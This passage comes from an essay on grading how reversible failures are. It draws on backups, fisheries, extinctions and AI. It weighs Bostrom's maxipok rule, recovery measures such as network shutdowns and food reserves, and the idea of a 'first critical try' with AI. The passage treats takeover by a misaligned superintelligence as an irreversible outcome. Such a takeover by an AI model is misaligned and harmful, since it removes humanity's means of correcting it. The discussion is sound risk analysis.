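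Grading irreversibility also shows where work on recovery could help. Gruetzemacher wants governments to make some impossible recoveries possible, even if they would still do serious harm, and to reduce the harm that such recoveries cause. Stopping a dangerous system might require shutting down networks or even electricity, which could threaten food, water and medical care for billions of people. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would limit that harm, and officials would be more likely to order a shutdown in time if they knew people could survive it.

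Finally, people can collect evidence about recovery before a disaster, as Grigorev does by testing his backups. A hospital could turn off its AI tools for a day and see how its doctors manage, and a government could rehearse a network shutdown in one region. Recovery from these small failures may be a poor guide to recovery from a large one, but the tests can still reveal that a supposed safeguard doesn't work.

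### Reasons to start with the worst outcome

If permanent loss is vastly worse than anything else, attention to the middle of the range may be a distraction. On the undiscounted figures in the table, cutting the chance of a permanent loss by one percentage point is worth as much as preventing a hundred losses that each last a century. Apollo's logarithmic scale tends to make such differences look small. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Under this rule, making a survivable disaster milder has no value unless it also makes a permanent one less likely.

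Bostrom doesn't present the rule as absolute, since people have other moral aims too. The rule is also hard to apply to small changes in risk. Nobody can measure a change of a millionth of a percentage point, and an action meant to lower the risk by that much might raise it instead. The argument is stronger for AI takeover if the probability is as high as Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo believes, because then even a crude estimate is enough to make preventing it a priority.

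Another objection to grading is that people may not learn how reversible a failure is until afterwards. In 1995 nobody could have known that northern cod would need another three decades. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a lack of recovery by some date does not show that the loss is permanent. Philosophers face the same difficulty in defining existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to judge a catastrophe by the prospects at the time or by what eventually happens. If a disaster left humanity with a 1% chance of recovery and humanity then recovered, the disaster could count as existential by the first standard but not by the second.

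This objection does not rule out grading, because a decision can use probabilities. In the forest example, suppose restoration is equally likely to cost 40 or to be impossible. Logging now is worth 75 on average, so the government should wait, although it would log at once if it were sure restoration would cost 40. The question about critical tries has the same problem, because developers can't be certain in advance which system will be the first able to take over.

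The most practical worry is that calling a failure recoverable will encourage people to risk it. Hillebrand and colleagues similarly feared that environmental limits would become targets. If better backups reduce the average loss from each mistaken command by 80%, and a company responds by letting its agents run ten times as many commands, its total losses double.

A high recovery rate can also mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and one catastrophe in ten would be permanent, so the risk of permanent loss is 1%. A new policy prevents most of the milder catastrophes and a few of the worst. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 4%, with one in five permanent, so the risk of permanent loss falls to 0.8%. The world is safer, but a government that judged the policy by the share of catastrophes people could recover from would think the policy had failed, because that share has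 dropped from 90% to 80%.

People can think in degrees and still take the worst outcomes seriously. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that there may be some cheap and simple technology that would end humanity. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) would rather ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence, and by 1960 they could. Nielsen still thinks superintelligent AI would very likely discover technologies of the kind Bostrom describes, and considers this its most worrying danger.

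### Are the two questions compatible?

The idea of a first critical try fits into the comparison table as a claim about one unfamiliar attempt. If that attempt failed, the recovery time would be "never", and the means of correction would not survive. Someone who grades failures by how reversible they are can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence would be at the irreversible end of the scale.

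Some irreversible losses are not failed critical tries. The extinction of the bucardo was permanent, but biologists could still learn from their mistakes and protect other animals. Meta could not take back LLaMA, but it could still decide how to release its next model. After a failed critical try, nobody could learn from the mistake and do better next time. Whether the means of correction survive therefore matters more than the other four answers, and a total score would hide this.

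The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can make a takeover less irreversible. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, invented values of 10% for p (the chance of a catastrophe), 50% for Q (the chance of recovery) and 2% for s give a 7% risk of permanent loss. Halving p reduces the risk to 4.5%, and so does raising Q to 75%, so in this example shutdown controls and food reserves are as valuable as prevention. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, Q is zero for that kind of catastrophe and preparation can't raise it, so only prevention helps. If Gruetzemacher is right, physical shutdown switches can raise Q.

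For most failures, asking how hard recovery would be is more useful than asking whether recovery is possible, because it distinguishes cases that a yes-or-no answer would group together. But it is safer to ask first whether a failure could destroy the means of correcting it. If those means would survive, the damage and recovery time show how much caution the failure deserves. If the failure might destroy them for everyone, developers should treat any attempt that risks it as critical, even if they think that outcome is unlikely, and look for evidence that would justify the attempt before making it.
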